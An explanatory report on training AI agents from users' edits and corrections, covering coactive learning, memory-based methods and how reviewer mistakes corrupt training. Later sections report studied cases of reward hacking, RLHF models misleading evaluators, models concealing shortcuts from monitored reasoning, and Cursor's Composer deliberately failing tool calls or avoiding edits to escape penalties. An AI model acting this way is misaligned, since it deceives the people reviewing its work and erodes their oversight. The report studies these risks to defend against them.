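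Their system describes each proposal by a list of numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight. It adds up the weighted features and proposes whatever scores highest. After a correction,

new weights = old weights + features of the corrected version − features of the proposal.

Suppose a payment has two features, each 0 or 1: whether it goes out much too early, and whether it risks arriving late. Paying on 3 June has the first, paying on 30 June has the second, and paying on 28 June has neither. The agent initially slightly favors early payment and slightly disfavors lateness.

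| | Weight: too early | Weight: risks lateness | Score, 3 June | Score, 28 June | Score, 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | −0.5 | **0.5** | 0 | −0.5 |
| After the clerk moves 3 June to 30 June | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | **0.5** |
| After she moves 30 June to 28 June | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | **0** | −0.5 |

From the first edit, the agent correctly learns that the clerk dislikes paying early, but it also wrongly learns that she likes to risk paying late. So on the next similar invoice, it proposes the due date. If the clerk notices the delay and picks the earlier date, that second edit corrects the mistake, and the agent proposes the best date from then on without anyone having told it what that date was.

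Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that this works in general if a weighted sum of the features can describe what the user wants. Let α be the share of the possible improvement that each correction achieves at least. The average shortfall from the best proposal after T rounds is then at most

constant / (α√T),

where the constant depends on the size of the features and of the user's true weights. Four times as many corrections halve the limit, and users who make half the possible improvement double it.

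In the proof, every correction moves the system's weights toward the user's true ones by exactly as much as it improved the proposal. But the weights can't grow quickly, because the system had scored its own proposal highest, so each update goes partly against its existing weights. The total improvement that users make over T rounds can therefore grow no faster than √T, and the average per round shrinks. If some edits fall short or do harm, the limit gains a term that more data doesn't remove (the next section covers errors in the edits).

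The researchers also checked whether ordinary behaviour yields real improvements. In data from 16 students answering questions with Google, they moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. The new order was better in about 60% of searches, worse in about 10%, and unchanged in most of the rest, even though some students had received deliberately scrambled results. Clicks are cruder than edits, so this is encouraging for edits, but a searcher who clicks a result hasn't seen a finished answer that could anchor them.

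### Learning from a push on the arm

Robots can learn from corrections in the same form. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a push on a robot's arm as information about how the person wants the task done, whereas most robots treat it as a disturbance and return to their planned path. If someone presses down on an arm that is carrying a mug high above a table, the robot works out the path that the push implies. It compares features of that path, such as height above the table, with those of the planned path, and shifts its weights on those features to favor the pushed path. The person doesn't have to push the arm to exactly the right height.

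*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the update of Shivaswamy and Joachims as a special case of a general method for robots.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that earlier methods learned from each push on a robot separately, although a person often needs several connected pushes to show what they want. Linked edits to a proposed payment can likewise be a single correction.

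A harder problem arises when the robot has no feature for what the person wants. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, found that even methods that track uncertainty fail in this case, because they compare the known explanations without checking whether any of them is right. Suppose the clerk delays a payment because the leaflets had a misprint. An agent whose only features are earliness and lateness will attribute the delay to one of them, and may start paying every supplier later.

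### Turning edits into written preferences

Language models can instead store what they learn as sentences, which don't depend on a fixed list of features. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* with a method called CIPHER, which leaves the model unchanged.

When a new task arrives, CIPHER turns its context into a list of numbers and finds the most similar past contexts, usually one or five. Each has a stored description of what the user seemed to want. If there are several descriptions, the model merges them into one. The agent then writes its draft with that description in its instructions, and the user edits the draft. If the changes are tiny, CIPHER stores the description it just used, since it evidently worked. If they are larger, CIPHER has the model infer the preference that best explains them and stores that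 instead. After the clerk's first edit, the entry might read "pays suppliers on the due date instead of early".

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4, a leading model at the time, both to write the drafts and to simulate a user whose hidden preferences varied with the kind of document. Over 200 rounds, the best version of CIPHER cut the total edit distance by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. An agent given the true preferences in advance would have cut it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER failed to learn a good deal about the preferences, especially for summaries.

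Context matters because a user who wants emoji in a tweet about a paper doesn't want them in notes on an encyclopaedia article. Two of the comparison methods inferred a single preference for all documents, and on summaries both required more editing than an agent that learned nothing. In a small test, three people edited drafts to match a preference they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the agent that knew the true preferences.

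Some of the same researchers later did the work with Misra, which uses the same two tasks but retrains the model. Others have kept the written memory and changed how the agent fills and uses it.

One difficulty with CIPHER is that the model has to guess why the user made an edit. PAHF, the system in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), lets the user tell it directly. If its memory holds nothing relevant, PAHF asks the user a question before acting and then acts on the answer. Otherwise, it acts on what it remembers. If the result is wrong, the user says so, and PAHF rewrites the matching note in its memory or adds a new one.

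The researchers tested it with simulated users, first as it learned their preferences and then after those preferences changed. The tasks included fetching household objects and shopping online. In the household tasks, an agent that only asked beforehand chose correctly 54% of the time at first, compared with 32% for an agent without memory. After the change, it fell to 36%, below the 45% for the agent without memory, because it already had a note on what the user liked and so didn't ask. Agents that learned from corrections reached about 68% after the change, and also asking beforehand added little.

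Corrections therefore matter most when the agent is confident and out of date. Liang and colleagues also prove that, if the agent's memory is otherwise enough to determine what to do, learning from the first mistake after each change of preference keeps the number of mistakes proportional to the number of changes. Without corrections, the number of mistakes keeps growing with the number of tasks.

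### Making sure the agent follows what it has stored

An agent may have the right preference in its memory and still ignore it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 142 cases from about two months of one person's work with coding agents. In each case, an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned some of these cases into 19 new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent followed an earlier correction, such as one to delete temporary files. Six models did the tasks under five conditions.

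| What the agent had to go on | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the rules as plain text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as plain text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks while it worked | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents failed 57.5% of the applicable checks. Poor retrieval explains only part of this, since they still failed almost half when they were given every rule. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. The rates come from one person's preferences and could differ a lot for someone else.

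TellOnce turns corrections into rules and, where possible, enforces them. It first determines whether a correction should last and where it applies, compares it with existing rules, and then prepares a check. A short program can check "Never pay an invoice more than two days before it is due" by comparing two dates, but a language model has to judge whether work follows "explain the important trade-offs". Before using a check, TellOnce generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call has to label these examples correctly without seeing the intended labels. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send the work back.

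In tests with simulated users, the researchers let each system learn from corrections and then gave it new tasks without any. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in every round without memory, in 93% of rounds with Mem0 and in 39% with TellOnce. Given the same rules as text, without enforcement, the model broke at least one in 56% of rounds. On a set of travel-planning tasks, text alone brought violations down to 14%, and enforcement reduced them only to 13%. TellOnce had little effect on how well the agents completed the tasks. It also used more computation than the systems it was compared with, so a simpler system given the same amount might close some of the gap.

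### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Final versions, thousands in the studies above | A training run | Only by testing the model |
| Preference training | Drafts and final versions, also thousands | About twice the training time for the same number of examples | Only by testing, though developers can compare the probabilities of draft and edit |
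| Edit distance as cost | Drafts and their edit distances | A cost model plus reinforcement learning | They can see which drafts the cost model rates badly |
| Coactive learning | Drafts and corrections, one at a time, plus suitable features | Very little | Yes, if the features have clear meanings |
| CIPHER | Drafts and edits, from the first one on | Up to three extra model calls per draft | Yes, as sentences they can change |
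| PAHF | Answers and spoken or written corrections | Extra model calls, and the user's time to answer | Yes, as short notes |
| TellOnce | Written corrections, even a single one | Extra model calls to learn and check rules | Yes, as rules with a record of violations |

The amount of data will often decide whether to retrain an agent on edits or give it written rules. In the review plan for 1,000 actions a day, reviewers edited about five payments daily. At that rate, collecting the 7,000 examples used in the German translation experiment would take more than five years, and the firm would have replaced the agent several times by then. The agent could learn from written rules within a week. A company that edits millions of passages has enough data to retrain a model, and style is hard to capture in rules, so imitation followed by preference training suits it better. Gao and colleagues also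 argue against retraining a model for each user, because it is expensive and risks undoing the model's safety testing.

Written memories also let people see what went wrong. In an example from *MemoSync* (2026), a system for managing a coding agent's memory, the agent wrote an amount as 12.5 although a stored rule required amounts in cents. An automatic audit marked the rule as violated and showed the user where. He made the rule compulsory for the next run, and the agent wrote 1250.

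The clerk could use the same kind of record to find the false lesson from her first edit. If the agent had stored "pay on the due date", she could change it to "pay two days before the due date". In a retrained model, the same lesson would be spread over billions of numbers, and a developer would have to notice the late payments, trace them to the edits that caused them and train the model again.

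## Allowing for what reviewers miss before training on their edits

An agent trained on its reviewers' edits can learn the reviewers' mistakes along with their corrections. The log doesn't mark which entries are mistakes, so a developer has to allow for them before training.

### Three faults in the log

A reviewer may leave a proposal unchanged without having checked it. Suppose the agent proposes paying €1,480 on the printer's €1,840 invoice and the clerk clicks "approve" without reading it. This does the most damage when the developer uses reinforcement learning to minimize edit distance, because the wrong payment gets the best possible score and training pushes the agent toward more proposals that score equally well. Imitation also trains the agent to propose €1,480, but the agent then repeats missed flaws only about as often as they occur in the log. The entry has no effect on preference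 training, because the draft and the final version are identical.

A reviewer who anchors on an agent's draft changes it less than she would need to in order to get what she wanted. This is most harmful when training by imitation, which uses the edited version as the target. It also means that edit distance understates how bad the draft was. If she anchors equally on all drafts, the same drafts still look best, but if she anchors more on a fluent draft, it will look better than it is.

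The log also records optional and harmful edits in the same way as needed ones. Optional edits distort edit distance most. If a clerk rewrites 40 words of a sound email to suit her taste, the agent receives a penalty of 40, but it receives a penalty of only one for a wrong payment that takes a single correction. Harmful edits do the most damage in preference training, which treats the edited version as better and so trains the agent to favor the wrong version over the right one. The students in Koponen and Salmi's study made both kinds of edit, so a developer who trains on every edit will probably train on some of each.

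### Why a partial improvement can be enough

Suppose the agent drafts 160-word emails and the clerk would write 100 words if she started from nothing. Anchored by the draft, she cuts it to 130. An agent that imitates her perfectly will write 130 words. Preference training uses her edit only as evidence that 130 words is better than 160, so an agent trained that way can go on to try 100.

Imitation can also get closer to the ideal if the developer repeats it with fresh edits. The clerk cuts the new 130-word drafts to 115 words, then the next 115-word drafts to about 108, and so on. Misra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about users, drafts approach the ideal over repeated rounds of editing. But a real clerk probably won't bother to edit once a draft is close enough. If she leaves anything under 120 words alone, the agent's drafts will stay at 115.

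By contrast, a model trained on preferences learns that shorter emails are better but not how short is too short, so it may write 60-word emails that leave out the delivery date. New corrections can fix this if the clerk notices the omission.

The limit that Shivaswamy and Joachims proved for coactive learning shows how differently the three faults affect learning. When a correction achieves less than the required share α of the possible improvement, the difference is called slack, and the limit on the agent's average shortfall becomes

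average slack / α + constant / (α√T),

where T is the number of rounds. More data shrinks only the second term.

Suppose α is 0.5 and we measure improvement in euros:

- An anchored edit that fixes half of a €100 flaw has no slack. It slows learning but adds nothing to the first term.
- A missed €100 flaw should have brought an improvement of €50 and brought none. The slack is €50, which becomes €100 after dividing by α.
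- A harmful edit that makes a perfect proposal €100 worse has a slack of €100, which becomes €200.

If reviewers miss 40 such flaws in 1,000 proposals, the first term is €4 per proposal. This is an upper limit, so the agent may do better. But it shows why a method that only needs edits to improve proposals works better with anchored edits than with missed flaws, which bring no improvement.

### What training removes and what it leaves

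Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are flawed. Sixty of the flaws, such as swapped digits, are easy to see, and reviewers catch 55 of them. The other 40, such as a payment that doesn't deduct an old credit note, are hidden, and reviewers catch five.

Suppose that training removes each kind of flaw in proportion to the share that reviewers caught. Perfect imitation of the final versions would do this, because they still contain five easily seen flaws and 35 hidden ones. The table assumes that reviewers repair every flaw they catch, do no damage and remain as good at spotting each kind as they were before. It also assumes that the tasks stay the same and training adds no new flaws.

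| Per 1,000 proposals | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily seen flaws | 60 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Hidden flaws | 40 | 35 | 31 |
| Share of proposals flawed | 10% | 4% | 3.1% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 22% | 14% |
| Proposals edited for a real flaw | 6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Flaws left after review | 40 | 31 | 27 |

After one round of training, the agent makes 60% fewer flawed proposals. Reviewers are as skilled and careful as before, but they now catch only 22% of the flaws because most of the remaining ones are of a kind they rarely notice. A manager who watches the edit rate sees it fall by 85%, while the number of flaws that get past review falls by only 22%.

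Changing the assumptions changes the result:

- The agent might learn a general rule from the five corrected credit notes and stop making that mistake altogether. Or five examples might be too few to teach it anything.
- Reviewers might relax. If they caught each kind half as often after the first round, about 36 flaws would get through, which is still fewer than 40.
- Reviewers might introduce flaws. If they added the hidden flaw to more than five sound proposals, there would be more of it in the final versions than in the drafts, and training would make it more common. Several clerks who share a false belief about credit notes could do this.
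- Training might turn easily seen flaws into hidden ones. If more than about ten of the 55 flaws it was supposed to remove came back in hidden form, more flaws would get past review than before training.

The most worrying possibility is that training on reviewers' edits turns visible flaws into hidden ones, because the edit rate would still fall and the agent would seem to have improved.

### The argument that training favours what escapes editing

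Mitchell and colleagues describe how training on approvals could make reviewers less careful. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation is fluent. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, so the agent learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then check the next plan even less carefully. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer rewards approval and reviewers sometimes approve bad plans.

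The argument needs three premises:

1. An agent's flaws differ in how easy they are to see.
2. Reviewers edit hidden flaws less often than visible ones.
3. Training makes edited proposals less likely and unedited ones more likely.

Hidden flaws will therefore make up a growing share of the flaws that remain, as they do in the table. But they will become more common overall only if reviewers edit the proposals that contain them less often than they edit the average proposal. This is because reviewers also leave most sound proposals alone, so training makes those more likely too.

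Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide the mathematics. They show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology also describes reinforcement learning. For a trait that anyone can judge from the output alone,

change in how common the trait is = covariance(new probability / old probability, trait).

A trait therefore has to appear in some outputs to spread, and it spreads if those outputs gain more probability than average, even if the reward has nothing to do with the trait.

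Suppose a round of training halves the probability of each proposal that reviewers edited and raises the others equally to make up the difference. In the example, reviewers edit 12.5% of the proposals with hidden flaws but only 6% of all proposals, so hidden flaws become slightly rarer. Now suppose that reviewers also make optional edits to 20% of sound proposals. (In Koponen and Salmi's study, students changed about a fifth of the words that were already fine.) If the proposals with hidden flaws are so polished that nobody makes optional edits to them, reviewers still edit only 12.5% of them, compared with 24% of all proposals.

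| Per 1,000 proposals | Before training | After, needed edits only | After, with optional edits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily seen flaws | 60 | 33 | 33 |
| Hidden flaws | 40 | 39 | 43 |
| Flaws left after review | 40 | 37 | 40 |

Training with the optional edits removes almost half of the easily seen flaws, but about as many flaws get past review as before. This result depends on whether hidden flaws come in more polished proposals. If reviewers made optional edits to those proposals as often as to others, hidden flaws would become rarer.

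The danger also depends on the training method. Using edit distance as a penalty fits the third premise best, because it rewards whatever reviewers leave alone. Training a model to imitate the edited versions makes a flaw more common only if reviewers add it more often than they remove it. Preference training doesn't directly reward unedited proposals, but it can make versions that nobody compared more likely.

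### How closely the evidence resembles training on edits

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with an answer suggested by a user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half of the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Agreement was never rewarded directly, but it had often coincided with correct answers during training. Training on edits could make a fluent style more common in the same way if reviewers tend to leave fluent drafts unedited. The experiment supports the mechanism but did not involve human reviewers.

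People's judgements of plans can depend on the wrong features. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered maths and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. They chose which of two plans looked more helpful, then followed one that the researchers had picked at random. The researchers measured how quickly and accurately people answered with each plan, allowing for differences in skill. The plan people preferred was the more helpful one less than 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People tended to prefer short plans and ones that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted which plan helped.

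These people judged the plans before using them, as someone does when approving an agent's plan. An editor who checks a payment against an invoice has better evidence than they did. Balepur and colleagues showed that the preferences are a flawed signal, but they didn't train a model on them, so their study doesn't show what effect that training would have. They did test six automated scoring models of the kind that developers use in training, and these also rated the preferred plans above the helpful ones.

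Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did train models on such a signal. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. One model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program. They approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the untrained models', though the trained models' work was hardly more often correct. With one version of the reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

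Training can turn visible flaws into hidden ones, as it did with the programming model. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for, but were still wrong.

This is the strongest evidence that training on human judgement can make flaws harder to see. However, the models were small and are now old, and the evaluators were short of time and judged the work without editing it. An editor who notices a mistake adds a correct version to the log for a model to learn from, which an approval or rejection doesn't provide. But edits are as misleading as judgements if nobody notices the mistake.

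A penalty can also teach a model to hide the signs of a problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run, which Google didn't use for any released model, put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to score well) became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. But signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

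Editing a payment differs from this because the clerk changes the payment itself. The two are much more alike when reviewers react to what the agent admits. For example, if an agent writes "I couldn't find the youth price, so I estimated it", and reviewers nearly always edit such proposals, training could teach the agent either to find the price or to leave out the admission.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models learn to care about what their grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in training, without safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents in which the reverse is true. The models then had to choose between keeping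 a promise and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader in this result was an automated program that scored vast numbers of attempts. A firm's few edits a day are unlikely to teach an agent as much about its reviewers. But the result matters for developers who train on millions of users' reactions, because they can't tell from an edit log whether an agent is trying to get the payment right or trying to satisfy reviewers. An agent that tries to satisfy reviewers will also behave well wherever they would notice a mistake.

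The closest case in real use is Composer, the coding agent made by Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains it on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the agent's changes stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so the agent learned to make such requests on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer changes and corrected the reward. They caught both problems, which left traces they could look for in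 the data, but a flaw that users never notice leaves no such trace, and incorrect code can stay in a project.

### Why edits are still worth using

This evidence doesn't show that training on edits usually makes an agent worse. In the example with two kinds of flaw, one round of training cut the flaws that got past review from 40 to 31, even though reviewers missed most of the hidden flaws. Training would do net harm only if something else went wrong, such as visible flaws turning into hidden ones.

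Training on edits also seems to teach preferences that hold for more than one reviewer. Misra and colleagues trained a model on one simulated user's edits of summaries, then tested it with another language model simulating the user. Their early combination of imitation and preference training reduced the edit distance per word from 0.85 to 0.18. But they measured success by the amount of editing, so a flaw that neither simulated user could detect would not have affected the result.

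The Amazon experiment with old post-edits had a better test, because professional translators judged the Hindi results independently. They found better style and fluency but slightly worse accuracy. Post-editors may fix clumsy phrasing more reliably than wrong meaning, which would explain this result, but the unusual training method may also have caused it. Such training would still help companies that care mostly about style, but it might not help one that translates medicine labels.

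### Correcting the data before training

A developer can start by giving unedited proposals less credit. In the example, 40 of the 940 unedited proposals, or 4.3%, are flawed. A model that predicts the loss from each proposal could therefore assign each unedited one 4.3% of the loss from a typical flaw instead of zero. This adjustment helps most when the share of flaws that reviewers catch varies. If they catch only 30% late in the day, 7.2% of the unedited proposals from that period are flawed, so those approvals should get less weight than approvals from the morning.

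Lower weights don't show which proposals are flawed, so the developer can also give more weight to the hidden flaws that reviewers did catch. If reviewers catch one in eight, counting each correction eight times restores the true proportion. But if that rate comes from catching five of 40 planted errors, its 95% interval runs from about 5.5% to 26%, so the right weight could be anywhere from 4 to 18. The weight will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Weighting can't make up for kinds of flaws that reviewers never catch, because there are no corrections to count.

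Rechecking a random sample of the accepted proposals finds some of the flaws reviewers missed. An expert who rechecks 200 of the 940 would find about seven hidden flaws, more than the reviewers caught in all 1,000 proposals. Each corrected version can go into the training data with extra weight to represent the proposals nobody rechecked. But an expert who also overlooks the credit note will confirm the mistake, and rechecking takes time. For the coactive method, Shivaswamy and Joachims show that updating after every 25 corrections instead of after each one makes the part of the limit that shrinks with data five times larger.

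In a from-scratch arm, people work without seeing the agent's draft, so the draft can't influence their examples. The review plan for 1,000 actions a day yields 80 payments a month prepared this way. The agent can draft the same payments without showing anyone, and comparing the two versions reveals flaws that reviewers might have accepted if they had seen the draft. The firm has to choose the payments at random, because employees would probably pick easy ones. People also make mistakes when they work from scratch, so someone has to check which version is right. For style, 80 emails written without a draft could show that the clerk wants 100 words rather than 130, but 80 may be too few to train a model on.

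The developer must also use the hidden labels on planted errors to keep them out of the training data. The same plan plants five errors a day, so if reviewers miss a quarter of them, they approve about 25 known errors a month. Training the agent to imitate approved proposals would then teach it to make those errors. The developer also has to remove any written rule that the agent has inferred from a planted error. Composer's deliberate tool failures show that an agent can exploit the practice of leaving examples out, but only if it can influence which ones are left out. It can't do that if the firm plants errors at random and hides the labels from it.

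Recording reasons helps to separate needed edits from optional ones. A clerk can choose "wrong", "my preference" or "something changed" when she saves an edit, and the developer can leave preferences out of the data on errors and use them to learn style. If she delayed a payment because one delivery had a misprint, a reason would also stop the agent from learning to pay every supplier late. But giving reasons takes time, and tired reviewers may click the first option. Reasons also can't reveal anchoring, since a person who feels that 130 words is about right doesn't know that she would have written 100 if she hadn't seen the proposal. And proposals that nobody edited usually come with no reason.

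### Judging the trained agent

None of these repairs guarantees sound data, so the developer needs to test the trained agent against something other than its reviewers' approval. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that training on preferences can support oversight only if someone audits approvals against independent measures. A firm can compare its payments with suppliers' statements some weeks later. For code, it can count the faults that appear in use. For text, an expert can judge versions from the old and new agents without knowing which agent wrote which.

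Such tests need a lot of data when flaws are rare. In the example, the share of proposals still flawed after review falls from 4% to 3.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the firm would need to check about 6,600 proposals from before the training and as many from after it. By contrast, a manager could see the misleading fall in the edit rate within a few days.

The firm can use fewer invoices if it gives both agents the same past ones, for which an accountant has already established the right payments. These should include some with hidden flaws that earlier audits found, and the developer must not train on them. If the firm keeps retraining and choosing the version that does best on this set, it will gradually select agents that suit these particular invoices, so it should regularly replace some of the invoices.
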